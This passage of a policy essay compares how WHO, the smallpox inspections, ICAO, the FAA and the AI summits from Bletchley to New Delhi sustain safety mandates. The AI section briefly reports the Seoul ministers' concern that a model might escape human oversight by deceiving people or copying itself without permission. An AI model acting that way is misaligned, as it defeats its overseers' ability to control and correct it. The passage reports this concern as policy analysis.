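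A contingency fund and an oversight committee also supported the programme. Members agreed to create the fund in 2015, and it lets WHO send people and supplies before donors respond to an appeal. The Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee examines the programme and publishes its findings. It originally reported to both WHO's Executive Board and the Assembly, but WHO changed its terms in 2018, and it now reports to the Assembly through the Director-General, whose management it has to judge.

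Norway supported the reform but did not want a separate agency within WHO. In *Reform of WHO's work in health emergency management* (2016), its delegation asked for crisis work to be integrated into WHO's work, with regional directors fully engaged in decisions. A team sent to a country needs the local office's contacts, but the single line of command means little if regional directors must agree to every move.

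### The test of COVID-19

WHO's emergency staff noticed reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The declaration came about one month after staff noticed the reports, compared with more than four months for Ebola.

WHO's members had an independent panel examine the response, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, president of Liberia during the Ebola epidemic. In May 2021 the panel concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, when its expert committee first met and failed to agree. The panel also blamed the Regulations for slowing WHO down. It was most critical of what followed the alarm, when most governments waited to see what would happen and wasted February.

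A separate committee of experts reviewed the Regulations and thought most of the text was sound. It put more of the blame on governments that had never built the required capacities or had ignored their obligations. The two reviews differ on how much of the Regulations to rewrite, but in both accounts the emergency programme did better than the governments it was supposed to get to act. WHO could not enter Wuhan without China's permission or make other governments prepare.

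In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their assessed contributions in steps until these cover half of its core budget. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency," and new duties on fair access to medicines and vaccines. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for all but the 11 countries that rejected them.

### After the American withdrawal

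President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. *Crucial WHO Health Emergency Response Faces Budget Cut of 25%* (Cullinan, 2025) reports that the United States had paid for about 20% of WHO's emergency appeals and a quarter of its core emergency programme. The United States also stopped WHO from spending US money already awarded, leaving field teams with obligations they could no longer pay for.

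By May 2026, the emergency workforce had shrunk by 23%, according to the oversight committee's report, which Ramakrishnan quotes. WHO as a whole expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff over roughly the same period. So managers didn't protect emergency work from the cuts, but they also didn't single it out as they had before Ebola.

The committee's other findings are more troubling, because a shortage of money does not explain them. The programme's head, whom the Director-General appoints directly, now ranks only as an Assistant Director-General and no longer has a permanent seat in WHO's top leadership group. Regional directors have regained many decisions about emergency staff and budgets. The committee said these arrangements depart in practice from the 2016 model. Members noted the committee's report at the 2026 Assembly, but Ramakrishnan found that few paid attention to these warnings.

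The contingency fund has never become the reserve that reviewers wanted. In 2025 it paid out $29.4 million for 24 emergencies and took in $10.6 million. In April 2026 it held $17.6 million, less than a fifth of the target set in 2015.

A new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested the weakened programme within weeks. PHM (2026), a briefing by the activist network People's Health Movement, reports that Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May, two days before the expert committee met. No Director-General had done that before. He also approved $3.9 million from the contingency fund, more than a fifth of its April balance. This was much bolder than the 2014 decision, but health workers had already counted over 500 suspected cases and 130 suspected deaths, so the virus had probably been spreading for some time before anyone identified it.

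In September Tedros denied that WHO was in crisis and ruled out another wave of cuts, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости in *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). Donors may make that promise hard to keep. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes Germany's draft 2027 budget, which would cut money for global health and crisis preparedness while the country's assessed contribution to WHO rises slightly.

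### A pandemic treaty that nobody can sign yet

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from studying them.

Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly so they can make tests and vaccines. Poorer countries fear that they will send samples abroad and then be unable to afford the vaccines. Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples in 2007 for this reason. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their production for WHO to distribute in a pandemic, and donate at least half of that.

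WHO members missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), and extended it to the World Health Assembly of May 2027, or a special session before then (WHO, 2026). In September they were still arguing over what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom the system's advisers should report to, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Negotiators met again in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* still gives May 2027 as the target.

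Benefit-sharing serves the treaty's safety goal, even though it can look like a second goal that has held the treaty up. WHO cannot trace a virus that governments keep to themselves, and reviewers predicted in 2011 that a one-sided deal would not last. The bargain resembles the IAEA's exchange of nuclear technology for inspection, except that the companies expected to supply the vaccines are mostly in rich countries, and one of the most important of those countries has left WHO.

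### Two laboratories and one virus

WHO has had far less trouble keeping up a much narrower duty concerning smallpox. Its vaccination campaign eradicated the disease, which the Assembly declared gone in 1980. Only two laboratories are still allowed to hold the live virus, variola: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a Russian centre called Vector near Novosibirsk. Routine vaccination ended decades ago, so an escape could start an epidemic among people with little or no immunity.

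A 2007 World Health Assembly resolution requires WHO to inspect the two laboratories that store smallpox virus every two years and publish the reports with sensitive details removed. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists 15 inspections between March 2009 and May 2026, eight in Atlanta and seven at Vector in Russia. Inspections have fallen behind schedule several times. Inspectors did not visit Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic and the start of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

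But they went back to Vector in 2023 and 2025, while the war continued. They also spent a week at the CDC in April and May 2026, a few months after the United States had left WHO. WHO (2026) reports that the team found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to address lesser problems.

A committee of scientists has met since 1999 to oversee the inspections and all research on the live virus, and it reports to the Assembly every year. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research* describes the committee's consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus for research on smallpox and the related disease mpox. The Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review the matter again by 2029.

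The duty has probably lasted partly because it is so small. Inspecting two buildings costs little, so other departments would gain almost nothing by taking the money. Inspections also have due dates, so anyone can see from WHO's list when one is late. A loss of preparedness for Ebola can't be dated in this way.

The United States and Russia also have political interests in supporting inspection. Each has reason to want outsiders inside the other's laboratory. Both need the tolerance of governments that would rather see the virus destroyed, and accepting inspection is an easy way to get it. The Assembly has returned to the subject repeatedly because members still disagree about destruction, and this has kept ministers' attention on an eradicated disease.

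The survival of the inspections is only a partial success. The Assembly once planned to have the stocks destroyed but has put this off for decades. The CDC and Vector, which want to keep the virus, both send representatives to the committee that advises on whether to keep it.

Inspectors also see only the stocks that governments have declared. In July 2014 a worker clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, some still holding live virus. WHO's inspections would not have found them, just as IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared buildings. A secret stock meant for weapons would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no inspectors.

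### Whether better health care is the best defence

Many governments doubt that outbreak work should be separate from other health work. PHM reports that at the 2026 Assembly, Indonesia argued that preparedness should be discussed as part of health systems, not only as a separate agenda item, and the Philippines asked for sustained investment in primary care. Tedros drew a similar link in his opening speech, according to EEAS's *The EU at the World Health Assembly* (2026).

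An outbreak is usually discovered when a sick person goes to a clinic. If the clinic has no nurse, or no laboratory to send samples to, the disease can spread undetected for months, as Ebola did in Guinea before March 2014. A larger emergency team in Geneva could not have responded to cases it did not know about. The 2011 reviewers wanted special funds and a reserve workforce, but they also listed better health care and economic development as ways to prepare.

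Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Nigeria. In July 2014, a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. Health officials traced patients' contacts using staff and an emergency centre from the polio programme, and the outbreak ended with 20 cases and eight deaths. The money that donors had reserved for polio also helped against Ebola. In early 2025, a Ugandan laboratory sequenced an Ebola virus in less than a day, after a year of preparation with WHO.

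However, these successes depended on specific skills, such as tracing contacts and identifying viruses, which a country with excellent hospitals can lack. Italy and the United States had far more doctors and intensive care beds than Nigeria when COVID-19 arrived, and both suffered terribly. Their older populations and the way the virus spreads explain some of that, but the comparison still shows that good hospitals are not enough.

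WHO's 2014–15 budget moved money from its own outbreak response teams to helping countries prepare. Ebola spread within months, before any country could have built a surveillance network, so the outbreak was not a fair test of this broader approach. But WHO already knew that few countries had met the 2012 deadline for building such networks, and it should have kept its own teams until more of them had.

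Defenders of a broad agenda could make their case easier to check by tying money for health systems to the capacities listed in the International Health Regulations. A donor can check whether a district laboratory can identify Ebola or whether a ministry answers WHO within a day, but "stronger health systems" can mean almost anything a government wants to buy. Even with excellent clinics, countries would still need an international body that can declare an emergency when the affected government would prefer silence, and that can send teams across borders.

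## Safety standards and audits in civil aviation

The governments that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) saw growth and safety as compatible. Under Article 44 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, the organization is to ensure the "safe and orderly growth" of international aviation. People fly less when they are afraid, so an industry that wants more passengers has a reason to prevent crashes. Aviation therefore looks like the more favorable case in the earlier model, in which work on one goal makes the other easier.

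Civil aviation has a very good safety record. ICAO counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, ten fewer than in 2024 although airlines flew more. Only four were fatal, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of those deaths to an Air India Boeing 787 that crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts accidents differently and found 51, eight of them fatal.

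Aviation has enough accidents for people to notice when safety gets worse. If the total doubled to 170 in a year, chance could not explain the increase, whereas the imaginary dam agency would need centuries of records to detect a similar change. Fatal accidents, however, are too rare to compare from one year to the next. If the true average were seven a year, chance alone would produce four or fewer in about 17% of years and ten or more in another 17%, so the fall from ten in 2024 to four in 2025 may mean very little.

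### How much passengers enforce safety

Passengers punish airlines for crashes less than one might expect. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a serious accident cost a US airline about 1% of its share value on average, far less than the accident cost society. They found little sign that passengers avoided an airline after an accident in the years before deregulation. Some airlines do suffer badly, such as ValuJet, a US budget carrier that lost so much trust after a crash in 1996 that it merged with a smaller airline and took its name. But passengers reacted only after the crash, because they could not see the poor maintenance that preceded it.

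Fear of losing customers has not been enough to make airlines and their regulators meet decent standards everywhere. When the United States began checking foreign regulators in the 1990s, it found deficiencies in two-thirds of those it assessed, though poverty explains part of that. The shared interest in safety probably helps most by making airlines willing to accept common rules, but growth and safety still compete for the same engineers in the month before a delivery date.

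### How ICAO makes a standard

Panels of specialists draft most technical proposals, and governments comment on them. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of 19 aviation experts, then recommends a text to the ICAO Council, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. The 36-state Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's member states object. The process usually takes about two years. ICAO now maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

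A state that won't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, within 60 days for an amendment. One government can therefore legally refuse to apply a standard, but it cannot block it for everyone else. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* notes that the legal duty to notify does not cover recommended practices.

Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognize one another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that refuses or fails to meet those standards gives other states a legal reason to keep its airlines out.

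### From American checks to global audits

The United States was the first to use that power systematically. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began developing a way to check whether foreign regulators met ICAO's standards. It launched the programme in 1992 and first published results in 1994 (FAA policy statement, Federal Register, 2022). A country that fails goes into Category 2, and its airlines cannot add routes to the United States. Since 2022 the FAA has also frozen a country's services at their current level once it gives notice that it has a safety concern and will reassess the country.

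By 2022, 90% of rated countries had passed, which the FAA presents as broad evidence that the programme works. Comparing this figure with the early results somewhat overstates the programme's success, because the FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, share flight codes with US carriers, or want to do either, and it removes inactive countries from the list. A country with a weak regulator can therefore drop out of the statistics without improving.

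At first, ICAO audited only the governments that asked. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that 85 states had requested an audit and that ICAO had completed 70. This was a good response, but more than half of the member states had not asked for one. In 1998 the ICAO Assembly approved and funded regular, mandatory audits, which began in January 1999. *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* explains that every government had to sign the same agreement with ICAO and could not alter it. The IAEA has never achieved comparable mandatory audits for reactor safety.

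Governments kept the full audit reports confidential for several years. Outsiders could obtain results only if the audited state released them, as Australia did (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). Then six major fatal accidents in August and September 2005 showed that old weaknesses remained. At a conference in March 2006, aviation chiefs from 153 states agreed to put results on ICAO's public website (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006, includes an account by the ICAO official who proposed the meeting). Most states chose to release only a one-page chart, according to *Going Public Again* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Today anyone can compare states' scores by subject on the *USOAP Results* page of ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme.

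ICAO's auditors examine governments rather than airlines. The worst result is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO issues when a state lets an operator or other licence holder keep operating below minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO sends the technical details to every member, and the state must report on how it is fixing the problem. Other governments then decide whether to restrict the state's airlines.

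The European Union's list of banned airlines had 154 names in June 2026, 126 of them because regulators in 16 countries were too weak (The Brussels Times, *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*, 2026). The prospect of losing routes, tourists and reputation gives a finance minister a reason to pay for inspectors. Nigeria raised its audit score from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026 (Logistafrica, *Nigeria*, 2026), and by August Zimbabwe had resolved a significant safety concern about its air navigation services (ATC News, *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)*, 2026).

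### What the scores measure

A state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily. Every question has the same weight, so a missing procedure can count as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO has added a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* compares the scores of 159 states in 2014 and 2024. The average rose from 62.5% to 68.7%, but the gains were uneven.

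| Part of a state's oversight system | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Responsible authorities | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
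| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

The first five rows describe the system a state sets up, and the last three describe how the state uses it. Average scores rose by 9.6 points in the first group and 3.7 in the second. Governments seem to find it much easier to write rules and appoint people than to make an airline fix a fault.

When ICAO audited states again, 50 scores rose and 39 fell. ICAO treats this as a sign that audits help, and it may be right, but there is no group of unaudited states for comparison. ICAO attributes the long fall in fatal accidents since 1999 to better technology and other measures as well as its audits.

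Many of the scores are also old. In 2025 ICAO carried out only 20 audits and related checks, and governments postponed seven, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that rate, checking all 193 members would take nearly ten years, even if each check covered a different state. The FAA considers its own assessments unreliable after two years without regular contact with the foreign regulator. The new head of ICAO's audit work wants to consider time limits on results, and a study group is reviewing the programme until May 2027.

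### Climate and the rest of the agenda

ICAO has taken on several new tasks since 2001, including cybersecurity, a carbon-offsetting scheme for airlines and a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025) still allocates C$169.2 million, or 44.9% of the total, to safety and security, compared with 6.7% to the environment and 4.3% to economic development. Safety and security have about 195 posts, and the environment has about 28.

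Safety's position is a little weaker than it appears from those figures. The safety line includes a one-time C$18.9 million that will not count towards the next budget's baseline, and without it the share would be about 42%. The safety audits themselves get C$22.9 million over three years, slightly less than the C$25.4 million for all environmental work.

ICAO's shortage of safety staff comes from underfunding, not from its climate work. Members have held their basic contributions flat in cash terms for years while asking ICAO to do more, and the new budget includes a real cut of 6.2% even after the one-time addition. ICAO reports that it has lost experts in accident investigation because of the funding gap. It has also lost experts on aircraft noise and on opening air transport markets, so the broader goals suffered too. Removing the climate goal would do little to reverse this drift unless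 members gave the savings to safety.

### The FAA's two duties

The US Congress created the FAA in 1958 to regulate aviation safety and also to promote civil aviation, and the two duties came into conflict. They attracted little public attention until 11 May 1996, when a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators without safety caps, and they ignited in the cargo hold. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested in a memo that the agency consider making ValuJet qualify for its certificate again. The agency's leaders said they had not seen the memo before the crash.

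That October, Congress removed promotion from the FAA's aims and made safety its highest priority. But the law still tells the FAA to encourage and develop civil aeronautics, and the legislators who negotiated the change said they did not expect it to affect the agency's organization or functions. They mainly wanted to settle public doubts about a conflict of interest. Congress had gone much further in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission.

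### How the 737 MAX got through

Boeing updated its 737 in the 2010s to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The new model, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in certain conditions. A false reading from a single sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without fully understanding how powerful Boeing had made it.

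The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to check the MAX's design. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work, and since 2009 large manufacturers have carried out this work through units of their own employees, who make findings on the FAA's behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans by late 2016. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents with delegated powers perceived undue pressure.

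Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate design checks to manufacturers, most recently in a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018. There are sensible reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone, and safety had improved for decades while the FAA delegated this work. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to take all of it back. But delegation can undo much of the benefit of separating a regulator from an industry, because the person checking the design still works for the company that wants to sell it.

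On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators recovered flight data that pointed to MCAS, and the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on new software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the FAA let it keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

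China grounded the aircraft the next day, and most other countries with MAX jets followed before the United States did on 13 March. A House of Representatives committee later blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. When the aircraft was grounded, the agency had been without a formal duty to promote aviation for 22 years. But pressure from Congress to delegate and the agency's dependence on Boeing's knowledge had much the same effect as that duty might have had.

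### Reform after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who exercise its powers, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must also validate assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of certain critical features.

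These rules deal mostly with design, but the next serious failure was a manufacturing error. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's plants and limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. Under the cap, Boeing had to improve quality before it could increase production, which is a stronger incentive than a fine that a large company can easily afford.

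In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX jets. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its staff to watch production more closely. That is plausible, and outsiders can check whether FAA inspectors spend the extra hours on the factory floor.

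### An investigator with no rules to defend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US aviation accidents but cannot issue regulations. Congress set it up in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in 1974 because investigators might have to criticize the department. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days but can refuse them.

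The 1996 ValuJet crash showed both the value and the weakness of having the NTSB investigate accidents while the FAA sets the rules. After a cargo fire on another airliner in 1988, the NTSB had urged the FAA to require fire detection and suppression in the kind of cargo hold that later burned on the ValuJet plane. The FAA refused, mainly because of the cost. When the NTSB investigated the ValuJet crash, it could name that refusal as one of the causes, which an FAA investigator would have found much harder. The FAA issued the requirement in 1998.

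An outside investigator can also find warnings that a regulator has collected and overlooked. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB reported that records showed helicopters and commercial planes coming too close near the airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021. The regulator already had access to this information but had not used it to close the helicopter route.

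ICAO requires investigations abroad too, solely to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In 2019 Indonesia's investigators criticized the design and certification of the MAX, although Boeing and the FAA were far more powerful. Many countries cannot do such work. Accident investigation has the lowest average audit score of any subject, 56.1%. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes airlines' concern that late reports are holding back improvements. Even the NTSB depends on political restraint, as President Trump showed when he removed one of its five members in May 2025.

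### Risks that may allow no second attempt

Most of aviation's success comes from learning from thousands of crashes and failures. Engineers have investigated them, and each new aircraft has to avoid mistakes that killed people in older ones. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a repair, on the assumption that the world could tolerate some chance of another crash. That was a bad decision even for an aircraft. With an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control, the second disaster might be far larger than the first, or the first might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. A regulator of such risks would have to halt use after the first serious warning and make the developer show that it had found the cause.

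Independent investigation would still be useful if it began with near misses. Pilots and controllers have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Investigators of other technologies could use the same method, provided they could demand company records and publish without the regulator's permission. They would learn less about hazards that develop in secret or cause no small failures before a large one.

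ICAO's audits are a better model for that kind of hazard than accident statistics, because auditors can examine a regulator's staff, powers and follow-up before anything goes wrong. The weak scores for resolving problems are a reason to test what inspectors do when they find a fault, not only whether they have a procedure. Several regulators should also be able to stop a product independently, as China did when it grounded the MAX without needing the FAA's agreement.

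Market access may be the hardest part of the aviation system to copy. Airlines need foreign airports, so other governments can quickly penalize a country with weak oversight by restricting its airlines. A laboratory or a software company can do dangerous work without operating abroad, and foreign governments can apply similar pressure only if it needs their customers, equipment or money.

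## Frontier risk at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

ICAO can audit its members because governments gave it a treaty, a budget and permanent staff. The AI summits have none of these. Their declarations have no legal force, but they are the closest thing the summits have to a charter. Comparing the declarations shows what happened on paper to the 2023 mandate to address frontier risk, which is the risk of severe harm from frontier AI, such as help in making weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

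### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain devoted the first summit to frontier AI safety. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the summit's declaration. The countries included the United States and China, but also others with no frontier developer, such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

The Bletchley Declaration begins with what AI could do for health, education and the UN's development goals. It then singles out frontier models, partly because nobody fully understood what they could do. The governments that agreed to it worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

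The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to keep it current as models improved. Each would also write its own risk-based policies, with safety tests and more openness from developers. They resolved to continue this work through existing bodies and "future international AI Safety Summits". But each country could adapt its approach to its own circumstances, and the only date in the text is 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again. They did not set up a secretariat or decide who would check whether the work had been done.

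A smaller group met on the second day to discuss how governments and companies could test frontier AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China had endorsed the general warning about frontier AI but is not on the list.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, which dropped "Safety" from its name. Leaders met by video on the first day, and those from the ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing session at Bletchley agreed on the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from a larger group met the next day and issued their own statement. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts, along with an annex on safety science.

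At Seoul, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The Bletchley text had touched on all three, but its agenda for further work covered only frontier risk. The Seoul leaders named no severe harm, although they noted the safety commitments companies had just made and supported cooperation among the new national safety institutes. In the annex they described safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", which makes safety sound like a means to innovation.

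The ministers used the same three goals as headings, but they wrote the most specific passage on frontier risk in any of the summits' main texts. Safety took up six of the 13 paragraphs under those headings, innovation four and inclusivity three. The ministers recognized that a model might help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

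They planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of capability or danger at which the risk would be severe unless developers took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. A group without China may find it easier to name particular weapons and failures, though the Seoul texts do not show whether China objected to anything.

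Adding two goals at Seoul did not weaken the ministers' commitments on safety, but it gave later hosts a precedent for treating frontier risk as one subject among several. Those hosts could change how much attention each subject received.

### Paris, February 2025

France co-chaired the third summit with India and called it the AI Action Summit. In 2024 the French organizers had divided the preparations into five themes and placed frontier risk under one of them, trust in AI. The other four were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

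Participants came from more than 100 countries. The final statement has six priorities, starting with wider access to AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The founding members of a new platform and incubator for public interest AI promised to support shared data, open models and technical help for poorer countries. Governments discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time and backed a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

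The passage on safety is mostly about the past. The signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They did not mention thresholds, although the ministers at Seoul had wanted proposals for them by then. They also left out the international scientific report on AI safety, which had come out in January after the same ministers asked to see it before the summit.

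Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes a note limiting the Paris statement to civil uses of AI. According to the note, the earlier summits took the same approach, so Paris did not narrow the series in that respect.

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused (Business Standard, 2025). US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two refusals should not count equally as votes against safety, because Britain wanted the statement to do more about at least one kind of danger, while the United States objected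 to restraint.

The United States, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign the Paris statement. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris. The other five that did not sign were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and wanted to spread the benefits of AI, especially to countries that lacked computing power, data and skilled workers. Nolan reported that New Delhi hosted heads of state and the chief executives of large technology companies for five days.

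The organizers called the declaration's seven subjects "chakras". Most sections describe the benefits of AI in one paragraph and "take note of" a voluntary project in the next, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The projects include a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and a playbook on training workers.

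The final text of the declaration, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "safe". The commentator for the Center for European Policy Analysis who pointed out the missing words had linked to a draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). The final version differs from that draft only in spelling, punctuation and the list of endorsers. The words were already missing nine days before the text was adopted, so leaders cannot have struck them out in a late argument at the summit. Someone may have removed them from an earlier draft, or the Indian drafters may never have included them.

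At Bletchley in 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they used similar wording, noting that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence refers to security aspects instead of risks and drops the urgency. In the same section, governments also recognized industry's voluntary measures and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and tests. Such tools could help a developer find dangerous behaviour in a model, but the governments did not mention any danger that developers should look for.

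Companies also made voluntary "frontier AI" commitments in New Delhi. According to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), these dealt with data on how people use AI.

The summit won much more support than Paris had. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. More joined later, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organizations. For the first time since Bletchley, the United States and China both endorsed a summit's main text. Britain also endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Governments this hostile to one another could agree on the declaration because it required so little of them.

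The embassy's list includes 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. These governments had warned of catastrophic harm a little over two years earlier, but the text they endorsed does not mention any harm.

### Comparing the declarations

The table covers the body of each declaration and leaves out titles, annexes and lists of countries. Lengths are approximate. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", but "security" excludes "cybersecurity".

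| Text | Words | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Security" | Severe harms named | Promises with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1,135 | 12 | 18 | 1 | "Catastrophic" harm through misuse or loss of control | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, leaders | 680 | 8 | 4 | 0 | None | None |
| Seoul, ministers | 1,700 | 20 | 22 | 6 | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Aim for proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
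| Paris | 795 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None | None, though it lists follow-up events in 2025 |
| New Delhi | 915 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None | None |

When the decline seems to begin depends on which Seoul text is counted. "Safety" and "risk" together appear 2.6 times per 100 words in the Bletchley Declaration and 1.8 times in the Seoul leaders' text, which would suggest that attention to the subject was already fading after six months. The Seoul ministers' text has a rate of 2.5, almost the same as Bletchley's, and describes more specific harms. The rate at Paris is 0.6, far below that of either Seoul text.

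Counting words does not show how they are used. The only use of "security" in the Bletchley Declaration refers to food security, and one of the six at Seoul is part of the name of the UN Security Council. Two of the four uses of "safety" in Paris refer to what earlier summits had done. The count of "safety" would also fall if a government replaced the word with "security" but continued to test models for the same dangers.

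The counts also don't measure commitment. At Bletchley, governments used "safety" and "risk" 30 times, but their only promise with a deadline was to meet again. The columns on harms and dates are more useful for measuring commitment, because testers can test for a named harm and outsiders can see when a government misses a date. The ministers at Seoul did best on both, and the Paris and New Delhi texts have nothing on frontier risk in either column.

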